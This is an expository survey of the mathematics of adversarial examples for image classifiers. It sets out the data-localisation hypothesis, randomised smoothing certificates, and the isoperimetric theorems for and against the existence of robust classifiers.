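# The data-localisation hypothesis: do natural data occupy small volumes, and what does that imply for robust classifiers?

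## Adversarial perturbations, guarantees and volume in high dimensions

The data-localisation hypothesis is that nearly all of the probability of natural data, such as photographs, sits in regions that fill a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proposed it in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, as part of a debate about classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Modern image classifiers are accurate on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can usually make one fail with a change too slight for a person to notice. Researchers had proved that, under broad assumptions, every classifier has this weakness. Pal and colleagues argued that natural images violate those assumptions because they occupy so little volume. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations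 via Data Localization*, extended the argument from faint changes across a whole picture to arbitrary changes in a few pixels.

### Images as points

A greyscale image with n pixels is a list of n brightness values. If each value is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the image is a point in the n-dimensional cube [0, 1]^n. This pixel cube contains every possible greyscale image of that size, and most of its points look like television static. The handwritten digits of MNIST are 28 by 28 pixels, so n is 784. The colour photographs of CIFAR-10 are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 coordinates. A 224 by 224 colour image, a common size for networks trained on the large ImageNet collection, has 150,528.

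An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a measure, and four are in common use. The l0 norm counts how many values change, the l1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, the l2 norm is their Euclidean length, and the l∞ norm is the largest single change. Here is how three changes to a CIFAR-10 image come out:

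| Change | l0 | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 values by 25/255 each | 100 | 9.8 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| All 3,072 values by 8/255 each | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

The change in the top row is the smallest possible in l0 and the largest possible in l∞. The change in the bottom row is the largest possible in l0 but the smallest of the three in l∞. A defence against one kind of attack may therefore do nothing against another. None of the norms matches human perception well. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) considers a norm ball useful because it explicitly specifies what the attacker may do, but warns against reading it as a theory of what looks similar.

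Tiny changes to many input values can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with a step of 0.007 per value, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They explained this using a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and decides by the total. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. The shift grows with n, while the l∞ size of the change stays at ε. For a 224 by 224 colour image and steps of 1/255, the shift is about 590 times the average weight size. Random steps of the same size mostly cancel, and if all weights were the same size, they would typically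 shift the total by only 1.5 times that size. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

### Attacks, certificates and existence

Let p be the distribution of inputs x with their true labels y, and let f be a classifier. The robust risk of f at size ε is

R(f, ε) = Pr[ there is an x̄ with d(x, x̄) ≤ ε and f(x̄) ≠ y ],

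where (x, y) is a random draw from p and d is the distance under the chosen norm. Inputs that f already gets wrong count as well, since x̄ may equal x. A classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if R(f, ε) ≤ δ. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, for example, f must answer correctly on at least 90% of random inputs and also everywhere within distance 0.5 of them. The formula compares the answer at x̄ with the label of the original x, so it makes sense only while ε is too small to change what the picture shows. And a low robust risk need not be an achievement. Pal and colleagues give the case of data with 95% dogs and 5% cats, where a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust risk of 5% at any ε.

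In practice, researchers mostly estimate robust risk by attacking the classifier. A search algorithm looks for a damaging x̄ near each test image, and the classifier's measured robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model correctly classified 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of images attacked with changes of up to 8/255 per value, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5% on clean images. The 75.28% is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may succeed where the known ones fail (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). Stronger attacks have already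 broken most of the early heuristic defences.

A certificate removes this doubt for one input by proving that no change within a stated region alters the prediction. When the region is a ball, its radius is the certified radius. One kind of certificate uses a limit on how fast a network's scores can change. If the winning class's lead over each rival can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, and every lead is greater than L·ε, the prediction stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε. Such proofs tend to be conservative. Zhao notes that global limits multiply the worst cases of successive layers, so a method may fail to certify a robust network. A certificate also guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of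 at least r. On the same test set, a classifier's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

A theorem that a robust classifier exists concerns a data distribution, not a trained network. It states that at least one function from inputs to labels has a robust risk of δ or less. That function may be one that no computer could evaluate in reasonable time, or that no training method could find from a realistic number of examples. Pal and colleagues say that their 2023 results do not, in general, supply an algorithm. High certified accuracy in a trained network would be good evidence that a robust classifier exists, but even many broken defences would not show that none does.

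### Randomised smoothing

The certificate that serves as the usual baseline makes no assumption about the data. It starts from any base classifier f. Make many copies of the input x, add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value of every copy, let f classify them all, and return the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if a class has a vote share p above one half, taken over all possible noise, the vote has the same winner at every point within l2 distance

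r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies.

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64, because Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. A change of that length could move a single value by 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or every value of a CIFAR-10 image by about 3. To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst base classifier compatible with a 90% vote. Its decision boundary is flat, perpendicular to the attacker's direction and 1.28σ from x. Moving x a distance t towards that boundary lowers the vote share to Φ(1.28 − t/σ), which falls to one half exactly when t = 0.64. Because such a base classifier is possible, guaranteeing a larger radius requires information beyond the vote share, and the structure of the data is an obvious candidate.

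Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a lower confidence bound on p, accepting at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. If the classifier gives 90,000 of the copies the same label, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius drops from 0.64 to 0.63. Even if all the copies get the same label, the certified radius is no more than about 3.8σ. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, taking 110 seconds per image. Base classifiers have improved since then. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models, image generators that work by removing noise, as the most effective way to clean the copies before classification. But the method still needs thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image, according to *LipNeXt* (2026), which favours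 deterministic certificates and considers even a 0.1% rate of false certificates too high for security-critical uses.

The noise is far larger than the attacks it guards against. In 3,072 dimensions with σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has length 28, more than forty times the certified radius in the example. Almost all of that length is in directions perpendicular to the attack, as is usual in high-dimensional space but not in three dimensions.

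### Expansion, shrinkage and volume

Two operations on sets turn robust risk into geometry. The ε-expansion of a set S, written S^{+ε}, adds all points within ε of S. The ε-shrinkage of a set A, written A^{−ε}, keeps only those points of A whose whole ε-ball lies inside A. Let A be the region where a classifier answers "cat". A cat picture is safe from changes of size ε when its entire ε-ball stays in A, so a robust classifier needs nearly all cat pictures to lie in A^{−ε}. Put the other way round, they must keep out of the ε-expansion of the region where the classifier gives any other answer. (At the edge of the input space, where part of the ball contains no legal image, the bookkeeping is slightly different.)

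Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a small reduction in radius removes most of the volume. Reducing the radius of a disc by 10% leaves 81% of its area. In n dimensions, the same reduction leaves a fraction 0.9^n of a ball's volume, which is about 10^-36 for n = 784, 10^-141 for n = 3,072 and 10^-6888 for n = 150,528. Even a 1% reduction leaves only 0.04% of the volume in 784 dimensions.

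Other shapes fare no better. Pal and colleagues show this for any region A inside a ball of radius 1, using the Brunn–Minkowski inequality. For two sets E and F, let E + F be the set of all sums of a point of E and a point of F. The inequality reads

Vol(E + F)^{1/n} ≥ Vol(E)^{1/n} + Vol(F)^{1/n}.

Let E be the shrunken region A^{−ε} and F a ball of radius ε. Their sum fits inside A, by the definition of shrinkage. The ball F contributes ε times the n-th root of the unit ball's volume, and that is at least ε·Vol(A)^{1/n}, because A lies in the unit ball. Rearranging gives

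Vol(A^{−ε}) ≤ (1 − ε)^n · Vol(A) ≤ e^{−nε} · Vol(A).

If a classifier is robust on cats, nearly all cat pictures fit into a set whose volume is exponentially small in n. This is the core of the 2023 argument that robustness implies small volume.

### Localisation and concentration of measure

The definition that captures "fits into a small volume" is short. A distribution q is localised with exponent a if there is a set S such that

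q(S) ≥ 1 − δ and Vol(S) ≤ C·exp(−a),

for a small δ and a constant C. Every distribution on the pixel cube satisfies this with a = 0 and C = 1, so the word has content only when a is large.

Pal and colleagues introduced the property in 2023 as "concentration", with the exponent fixed at n·ε. A year later they took the dimension out of the exponent, so that one definition could cover both l2 and l0 attacks, and renamed the property "localisation" to distinguish it from concentration of measure, an older idea in probability theory. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) also changed the word to avoid this confusion.

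Whether Vol(S) counts as small depends on the volume of the whole space. The pixel cube has volume 1, so there Vol(S) is the fraction of all possible images that lie in S. The 2023 paper works in a ball of radius 1, whose volume in 784 dimensions is about 10^-653, so there a tiny Vol(S) is meaningful only relative to the volume of the ball. A set of small volume can still be large in extent. For example, the images whose first pixel lies within 10^-10 of mid-grey form a slab of volume 2 × 10^-10 that spans the cube in every other direction. If the first pixel of every image in a class is exactly black, the class has volume zero and satisfies the definition for any exponent.

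Concentration of measure is about distance. A distribution q has this property if, for every set S holding at least half the probability, almost all the rest lies close to S. The concentration function measures the worst case:

α(t) = the largest value of 1 − q(S^{+t}) over all sets S with q(S) ≥ 1/2,

strictly a supremum, and the property requires α(t) to fall very fast as t grows.

Pal and colleagues separate the two ideas with the uniform distribution on a small cube [0, s]^n. Its volume is s^n, so with δ = 0 its localisation exponent is n·ln(1/s). For s = 1 the exponent is zero. For s = 0.5 and n = 784 it is 543, and the cube fills about 10^-236 of the space. Concentration of measure, with distance counted in changed pixels, ignores s altogether: α(t) is at most 2·exp(−t²/n) for every side length. With n = 784 and t = 84, that is 0.025%. Whatever set holds half the probability, all but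 0.025% of the distribution lies within 84 pixel changes of it, and this is as true of the full pixel cube as of a speck in its corner. (Under the l2 norm the side length does matter, since shrinking the cube shortens every distance.)

The uniform distribution on the whole pixel cube therefore has concentration of measure without localisation. An example of localisation without concentration is a distribution with half its probability in the cube [0, s]^n and half in [1 − s, 1]^n, where s is well below one half. The total volume is 2·s^n, so the distribution is strongly localised. But any image in one cube differs from any image in the other at every pixel, so α(t) stays at one half until t reaches n. If one cube holds the cats and the other the dogs, a robust classifier is easy to write down.

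The uniform distribution on a high-dimensional space has concentration of measure, which means that large regions lose nearly all their volume when they shrink. Impossibility theorems apply this fact to data that are spread out much like the uniform distribution. Pal and colleagues use the same fact to conclude that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be far from uniform.

### The hypothesis and the four views

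In these terms, the data-localisation hypothesis is that the class distributions of natural images are localised with large exponents. Concluding that a robust classifier exists requires strong localisation, which means that each class has a set holding most of its probability, and little of that class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. The original case for the hypothesis was indirect. People recognise slightly altered photographs without trouble, so a robust classifier seems to exist, and by the 2023 theorem localisation follows. The premise about people is the least certain step. Salvatore and colleagues claim only that human vision is far more robust than any network, or at least that the changes that fool networks do not fool humans. The weaker claim could be true even if there are small changes, aimed at human vision itself, that nobody has found.

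Researchers disagree about what decides whether a robust classifier exists or can be found. Some hold that adversarial examples are unavoidable, because in high dimensions any distribution that spreads widely enough leaves almost every input close to an error or to another class. Pal and colleagues hold that this argument does not apply to data confined to small, well-separated volumes, and that such data allow robust classifiers. Others think the distance between classes matters rather than their volume, since a robust classifier exists if inputs from different classes lie more than 2ε apart, however much space each class fills. A fourth group accepts that robust classifiers exist but thinks they are hard to learn, since finding one may take far more data or computation than finding one that is only accurate.

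## The view that adversarial examples are unavoidable

The theorems behind this view apply to every possible classifier. Most of them use isoperimetric inequalities, which set a minimum on how much a set grows when it expands. The oldest such inequality says that, of all shapes in the plane with a given area, a disc gains the least area when its edge moves outwards by a thin margin. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that for a Gaussian distribution, the shape that gains the least probability is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If a set holds a share Φ(a) of a standard Gaussian distribution, its ε-expansion holds at least Φ(a + ε). A set with half the probability has a = 0, so expanding it by 2 raises its share to at least 97.7%. That figure is the same in any number of dimensions n, while the typical distance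 of a point from the centre grows as √n and reaches 55 for n = 3,072.

At most one of a classifier's answers can cover more than half of a distribution. For any other answer, the region where the classifier gives a different answer holds at least half the probability. Expanding that region slightly therefore makes it cover nearly everything, including nearly all the inputs that received the original answer.

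### Concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a problem simple enough to analyse exactly in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Points are drawn uniformly from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere each point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. But when they searched along the surface of the inner sphere from random starting points, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The same search found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions.

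Their theorem explains the short distance. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

A classifier would have to gather its errors in a round cap at one pole to keep them as far as possible from everything else. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator, and even a cap with 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million limits it to 0.23. Doubling the distance from 0.10 would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances came close to this limit.

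The theorem does not apply to a classifier without errors, and one is easy to find for this dataset. The rule "outer sphere if the distance from the centre exceeds 1.15" is always right, and no change shorter than 0.15 can make it misclassify a point. A network with quadratic units learned a perfect boundary from 50 million examples. When trained on one million, it had an estimated error rate of 10^-20 and still had adversarial examples. On this dataset, therefore, the only way to make a classifier much more robust is to reduce its errors. The two spheres are surfaces and have no volume in 500-dimensional space, but this does not help a classifier that makes errors, because the theorem depends on how evenly the data cover the sphere.

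### Images from a Gaussian latent space

Image generators can produce convincing photographs from random numbers. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) model the data as the output of such a generator. The generator draws a latent vector z of d independent Gaussian numbers, and a function g turns z into an image. The main assumption is that g is smooth, meaning that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t, for some constant L.

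The proof carries the classifier's regions back into the latent space. If no class has more than half the probability, then for each class the others together hold at least half of the Gaussian distribution. Expanding them by η/L captures nearly all of it, and a latent step of length η/L changes the image by at most η. A share of at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²))

of images can therefore change class through an alteration of length η or less. For η = 2L the share is 83%. If the images are scaled so that their average length matches that of z, which is about √d, and L is 1, such a change is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

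This version of the case is strong partly because the bound applies even to a perfect classifier. The generator can also produce the altered image, so the attack need not leave the data distribution. The argument still works if the generator is inexact. If its images would match the real distribution after moving by an average distance δ, the bound on the average attack grows only by δ. Adding classes makes classifiers more vulnerable, because more of the space around each class then belongs to other classes.

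The bounds were loose on real datasets, where networks were far more fragile than the theory required. Fawzi and colleagues fitted generators with 100 latent dimensions and compared the theory with attacks on trained networks. For CIFAR-10, the theory guarantees that a quarter of images can change class through alterations of at most 10% of their length. On a uniformly mid-grey image, a 10% alteration could shift every value by about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. For the most robust network they tested, which had been trained on attacked images, alterations of 0.2% were enough to change the class of a quarter of images. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the bound was 36%, but alterations of 0.4% to 1.4% were enough, depending on the network.

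Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if people really do withstand all small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large number of latent dimensions. A gap between the classes could make such robustness possible, but low volume alone could not, since even a smooth generator with 100 latent dimensions produces images that fill no volume in the 3,072-dimensional pixel cube. A smooth generator cannot leave a gap, because the Gaussian distribution it samples from has no holes and a continuous function cannot create one, so some generated images always lie between any two classes. A generator that uses a separate function for each class can leave a gap, and Fawzi and colleagues mention such generators as an example of non-smooth ones.

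### The theorem on the pixel cube

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) worked directly with pixel values. They allowed each class to have any distribution on the pixel cube with probability density at most U. The lowest possible U is 1, for the uniform distribution on the whole cube, and a class spread evenly over a volume V has U = 1/V. For changes measured in l2, their argument has four steps.

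1. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns a region A with at most half the cube's volume. The complement of A then has at least half.
2. Compare the cube with Gaussian space. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian vector gives a uniformly random point of the cube. Because Φ never rises faster than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least 2.5. Expanding the complement by ε in the cube therefore captures at least as much as expanding a half-space by √(2π)·ε in Gaussian space, which is Φ(√(2π)·ε).
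3. The points left over make up A^{−ε}, the only place where images of this class are safe. By a standard estimate for the tail of a bell curve, their volume is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε).
4. Since the density is at most U, the class has at most U times that much probability there.

A random image of the class is thus misclassified or attackable with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected it from the proof.)

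With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%. A change of length 1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by less than five brightness levels. The diameter of the cube, from all black to all white, is about 55. The formula does not include the number of pixels, so the same U and ε give the same probability for larger images, even though ε is then a smaller fraction of the diameter.

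The result depends on the norm. For changes to a few values, Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar bound, 1 − 2U·exp(−ε²/n), where ε is the number of changed values. With U = 1, changing 150 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values is enough to cause misclassification for 99.9% of images. For l∞ they obtained the same bound as for l2, but it is of little use because the l∞ changes of interest are far smaller than 1. At ε = 8/255, the bound is negative even for U = 1.

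The theorem is strongest when U = 1, but a class is then spread uniformly over the cube and consists of static. Any rule that divides static into two sizeable classes, including the correct rule if there is one, puts most images near the dividing line. The altered image may then truly belong to the other class, in which case the classifier has made no mistake that a person would recognise.

### How large the density bound can be

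The guarantee vanishes once U reaches 2πε·exp(πε²). For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the last column of this table gives the side s of a smaller cube [0, s]^n on which a uniform distribution has this value of U.

| ε | Share misclassified or attackable if U = 1 | U at which the guarantee vanishes | Side s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at least 85.5% | 6.9 | 0.9994 |
| 1 | at least 99.3% | 145 | 0.9984 |
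| 2 | at least 99.99997% | 3.6 million | 0.995 |
| 10 | practically all | 1.7 × 10^138 | 0.90 |

Even a tiny departure from uniformity can remove the theorem's guarantee. If a class is spread evenly over all images whose values stop at 254/255 instead of 1, its U is about 175,000, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything at ε = 1. A class with localisation exponent a has a U of roughly e^a or more, so the theorem gives a guarantee only when πε² exceeds about a. For a uniform distribution on a cube with side one half, a is 2,129, so ε must exceed about 26, nearly half the diameter of the full cube.

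Yet a class can pass the threshold without becoming any safer. If two classes are both spread evenly over [0, s]^n, the cube can be rescaled to [0, 1]^n and the theorem applied with U = 1. Any classifier must assign at least one of the two classes no more than half of the small cube, and 99.3% of that class is then misclassified or attackable at ε = s. For s = 254/255, this is almost the original result. A large U means that one proof no longer applies, but it does not show that a robust classifier exists.

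U is also a crude measure, because it is a maximum. If 1% of a class consisted of copies of a single image, U would be infinite, although the bound would still apply to the other 99%. The definition of localisation avoids this problem because it depends on where most of the probability lies.

Shafahi and colleagues recognised that real images might lie on thin surfaces with infinite density. They proposed adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the surface some thickness, and then attacking the noisy images. This makes U finite but not necessarily small. For example, noise of up to 8/255 either way turns a single CIFAR-10 image into a distribution with a density of about 10^3694. They also considered a classifier that may answer "don't know". Its labelled regions could be very small, so an attacker might be unable to change a cat image's label to "dog" but could still change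 it to "don't know".

### Starting from the classifier's errors

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, expanded the error region E, the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, using only the concentration function α of the data, without the density bound. If the error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within distance b of an error, and all but a share of at most α(b₂) lie within b + b₂ of one.

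To see why, suppose instead that the b-expansion of E held at most half the probability. The inputs outside it would then hold at least half, so by the definition of α, at most a share α(b) of the distribution would lie more than b away from them. Every point of E is that far away, so the error rate could be at most α(b), which contradicts the assumption.

For the uniform distribution on the pixel cube, Shafahi and colleagues' inequality gives α(t) ≤ 1 − Φ(√(2π)·t). With an error rate of 1%, at least half of all images lie within 0.93 of an error and at least 99% lie within 1.86. At an error rate of one in a million, these distances are only 1.90 and 2.82. Large improvements in accuracy therefore add little robustness, as on the spheres.

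The argument requires a nonzero error rate, because otherwise there is no error region to expand. This requirement follows from the definition used by Mahloujifar and colleagues, who count an altered input as a successful attack only if the classifier's answer is wrong for the altered input itself. Under that definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. Robust risk instead compares the answer with the original input's label, so a perfect classifier can still be attackable if two classes lie close together. The two definitions agree as long as ε is too small to change the true label.

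Their theorem covers many distributions, including uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, Gaussian distributions and, under the l0 norm, any distribution whose coordinates are independent. For independent coordinates, if each input has 3,072 values and the classifier's error rate is 1%, changing about 128 values is enough to cause an error on half of all inputs, and changing about 256 is enough for 99%. Under l0, the cube's side length makes no difference, so the theorem still applies when the data occupy a small volume. Data in well-separated pieces can be an exception, because errors in one piece may be far from everything in the others. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images have concentration of measure.

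Dohmatob (2018), in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, applied the idea to each class separately. The theorem assumes that a class satisfies a transportation-cost inequality, a condition that implies concentration of measure and holds for Gaussian distributions, for example. If a classifier makes any errors on such a class, its accuracy there collapses once ε passes a threshold. The threshold is proportional to the spread of the class and grows only as the square root of the logarithm of one over the error rate. Distance between classes does not protect an imperfect classifier, because the errors lie within the class itself. The theorem again does not cover a classifier that makes no errors on the class.

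### Counting every possible image

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) gives a bound that does not depend on the data distribution. It considers all digital images of a given size and bit depth, and treats two images as neighbours if they differ in one value. An isoperimetric inequality for this network shows that if a classifier assigns a class to no more than half of all images, then less than a fraction 2·exp(−2c²) of the images in that class are robust to changes in 2 + c·√n values.

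In a CIFAR-10-sized image, changing 92 of the 3,072 values is enough to move 99% of the images in any such region out of it. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the figure is about 630 of 150,528. No theorem about all classifiers could improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Dai and Gifford proved this with a classifier that adds up all the values and answers according to whether the total is above or below its midpoint. It withstands a number of changes that also grows as √n.

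Unlike the theorem on the pixel cube, Dai and Gifford's theorem has no exception for small classes. A region containing a trillionth of all images is as fragile as one containing a third. Its weakness is that "99% of the images" gives every image in the region equal weight. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" for everything within some distance of a cat photograph. Nearly all the images in that region lie close to its edge, as the theorem requires, while the photographs are well inside it. The theorem rules out robustness for an image chosen at random from the region, but natural images are very far from a random choice.

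Dai and Gifford also apply the bound to people. They imagine someone in a room who labels each image shown on a screen, or gives it no label if it looks like static. Most possible images look like static, so the labelled ones make up less than half, and small changes can make nearly all of them meaningless. Dai and Gifford compare this to line drawings, where changing a few pixels is enough to show a parachute. They conclude that a vision system aligned with human sight should not be robust to every small change, because human sight is not. This is a fair point about l0 and l1, where a line drawing counts as small, but by their own account such drawings can still be large in l2. The labelled images also lie mostly near the edge of their region, so most of them must be barely recognisable shapes in noise. If people can no longer recognise those shapes after a few changes, that is only weak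 evidence about clear photographs.

### Random networks

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, applied isoperimetry to networks instead of data. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Daniely fixed an arbitrary input and drew the weights at random, as engineers do before training. Rotating the list of channel values at every position then has the same effect, on average, as drawing new weights. If the network's activation functions are odd (σ(−x) = −σ(x)), the output is positive for half of these rotations and negative for the other half, ignoring outputs of exactly zero. The isoperimetric inequality for rotations implies that, with high probability, an input whose output has the opposite sign lies close to the original. Daniely also proved a version for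 constant-depth networks with the more common ReLU activation.

The distance to the adversarial example, relative to the length of the input, shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of channels at each position. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the guarantee is strong only for inputs with many more. The proof is simple, but it also gives no method for finding the adversarial example. Earlier work on fully connected random networks did give one, and according to Daniely, a single gradient step is enough for those networks.

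This theorem holds for any fixed input, so it does not depend on how the data are distributed. It gives a reason to expect networks to be fragile at the start of training, but it cannot show that a robust classifier for natural images is impossible, because training may produce a very different function.

### What the theorems imply for real images

Shafahi and colleagues examined whether their bound explains the weakness of image classifiers. Researchers often blamed high resolution, since networks for large photographs were easier to fool than networks for MNIST. To test this explanation, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. They proved that if every classifier of the original digits fails with some probability against changes of length ε, every classifier of the enlarged digits fails with at least that probability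 against changes of length bε, and the reverse also holds. Enlarging an image also multiplies its length as a vector by b, so the relative size of the attack stays the same. The proof converts a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other by copying pixels or averaging blocks.

Ordinary networks nevertheless became easier to fool as the digit images got larger. The limit had not changed, so this must be a fault of training. Networks trained on attacked images behaved as the theory predicts. The length of the changes they could withstand doubled when the images went from 28 to 56 pixels a side, and doubled again at 112.

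Shafahi and colleagues then compared the 56 by 56 digits, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without training on attacked images. The researchers attributed this at least partly to a lower U, because CIFAR-10's neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated and its images more varied. They did not measure U for either dataset. U is infinite for the enlarged digits because images made of exact copies of pixels fill no volume, so the cube theorem gives no bound for them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found the pixel-duplication test too simple to be conclusive, and their own volume estimates for higher-resolution images make the bound negative.

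Shafahi and colleagues called the question in their title "ill-posed". They argued that every classification problem has some limit on robustness, which depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker. They considered it impossible to know the exact properties of real image distributions, so they did not claim to have proved that adversarial photographs are inevitable. But they suspected that for complex images in high dimensions the limits "may be far worse than our intuition tells us".

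## The view that data confined to small volumes allow robust classifiers

The impossibility theorems guarantee attackable images only for classes that spread widely over the input space. In 2023 Pal and colleagues proved two theorems about when a robust classifier exists, with changes to the input measured in l2. The first shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a small volume. The second, which matters more to the argument, shows that one does exist if each class has a set containing most of its probability and these sets lie far enough apart.

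### Robustness implies a small volume

The first theorem assumes that all inputs lie in the l2 ball of radius 1 around the origin. It also assumes a margin: every image of every class lies at least ε inside the surface of this ball, so that no attack of size ε can leave it. Write q_k for the distribution of class k. If some classifier f has a robust risk of at most δ at size ε, then at least one class k has a set S with

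q_k(S) ≥ 1 − δ and Vol(S) ≤ Vol(A)·exp(−nε),

where A is the region in which f answers k. The proof has three steps.

1. Find a class that f handles well. The robust risk is an average over the classes of the share of each class that f gets wrong or an attacker can change. If the average is at most δ, at least one class has a share of at most δ.
2. Locate the safe images of that class. They are the images in the shrinkage A^{−ε}, with one possible exception: an image whose ε-ball leaves A only at points outside the unit ball, where there are no inputs. Such an image lies within ε of the surface, so the margin assumption excludes it. A^{−ε} therefore holds at least 1 − δ of the class.
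3. Bound the volume. By the Brunn–Minkowski argument given earlier, A^{−ε} has a volume of at most exp(−nε)·Vol(A), so it can serve as S.

The proof does not depend on the type of function f or the shape of A. It also does not require each image to have a single true label, because the robust risk compares the classifier's output with a label drawn at random together with the image.

If all K classes are equally common, the conclusion extends to every class, with Kδ in place of δ and the volume of the largest decision region in place of Vol(A). This is because a single class with a robust risk above Kδ would push the average above δ. The result weakens quickly as classes are added. With ten classes and a robust risk of 5%, it shows only that at least half of each class lies in a small set. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, it gives no information unless the robust risk is below 0.1%.

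### Why a small volume is not enough

The converse of the first theorem is false. Pal and colleagues point out that all the classes might be localised on the same small set, in which case even an accurate classifier might not exist. Localising the classes on separate small sets does not guarantee a robust classifier either. For example, inside the pixel cube for CIFAR-10 images, two classes could divide the smaller cube [0, 0.5]^n, with one uniform on the half where the first value is below 0.25 and the other uniform on the other half. Each class fills about 10^-925 of the pixel cube, and a classifier that uses only the first value is always right. But the rescaling argument for two classes that share a small cube also applies here, and it shows that for any classifier, at least 98.8% of one class is either misclassified or attackable with changes of length 0.5.

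So the sets must also lie apart. A data distribution is strongly localised, with parameters (ε, δ, γ), if each class k has a set S_k such that

q_k(S_k) ≥ 1 − δ and q_k(all points within 2ε of some S_j with j ≠ k) ≤ γ.

Pal and colleagues proved that under these conditions there is a classifier with a robust risk of at most δ + γ at size ε.

They constructed the classifier by expanding every set S_k by ε and removing from each expanded set S_k^{+ε} any points that also belong to another class's expanded set. The remaining region is C_k. The classifier outputs k on C_k and an arbitrary fixed class at points outside all of these regions.

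To see that it works, let x be an image of class k that lies in S_k and is more than 2ε from all the other sets. If an attacker moves x by at most ε to x̄, then x̄ lies in S_k^{+ε}. If x̄ were also within ε of some other set S_j, then x would be within 2ε of S_j, which contradicts the choice of x. So x̄ lies in C_k, and the classifier still outputs k. This can fail only for images outside S_k, which occur with probability at most δ, and images within 2ε of another set, which occur with probability at most γ.

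The argument uses the triangle inequality and nothing else about the distance. In 2024 Pal and colleagues accordingly proved the theorem for every distance, on the pixel cube and without a margin. (The volumes of the sets do not enter the proof at all.)

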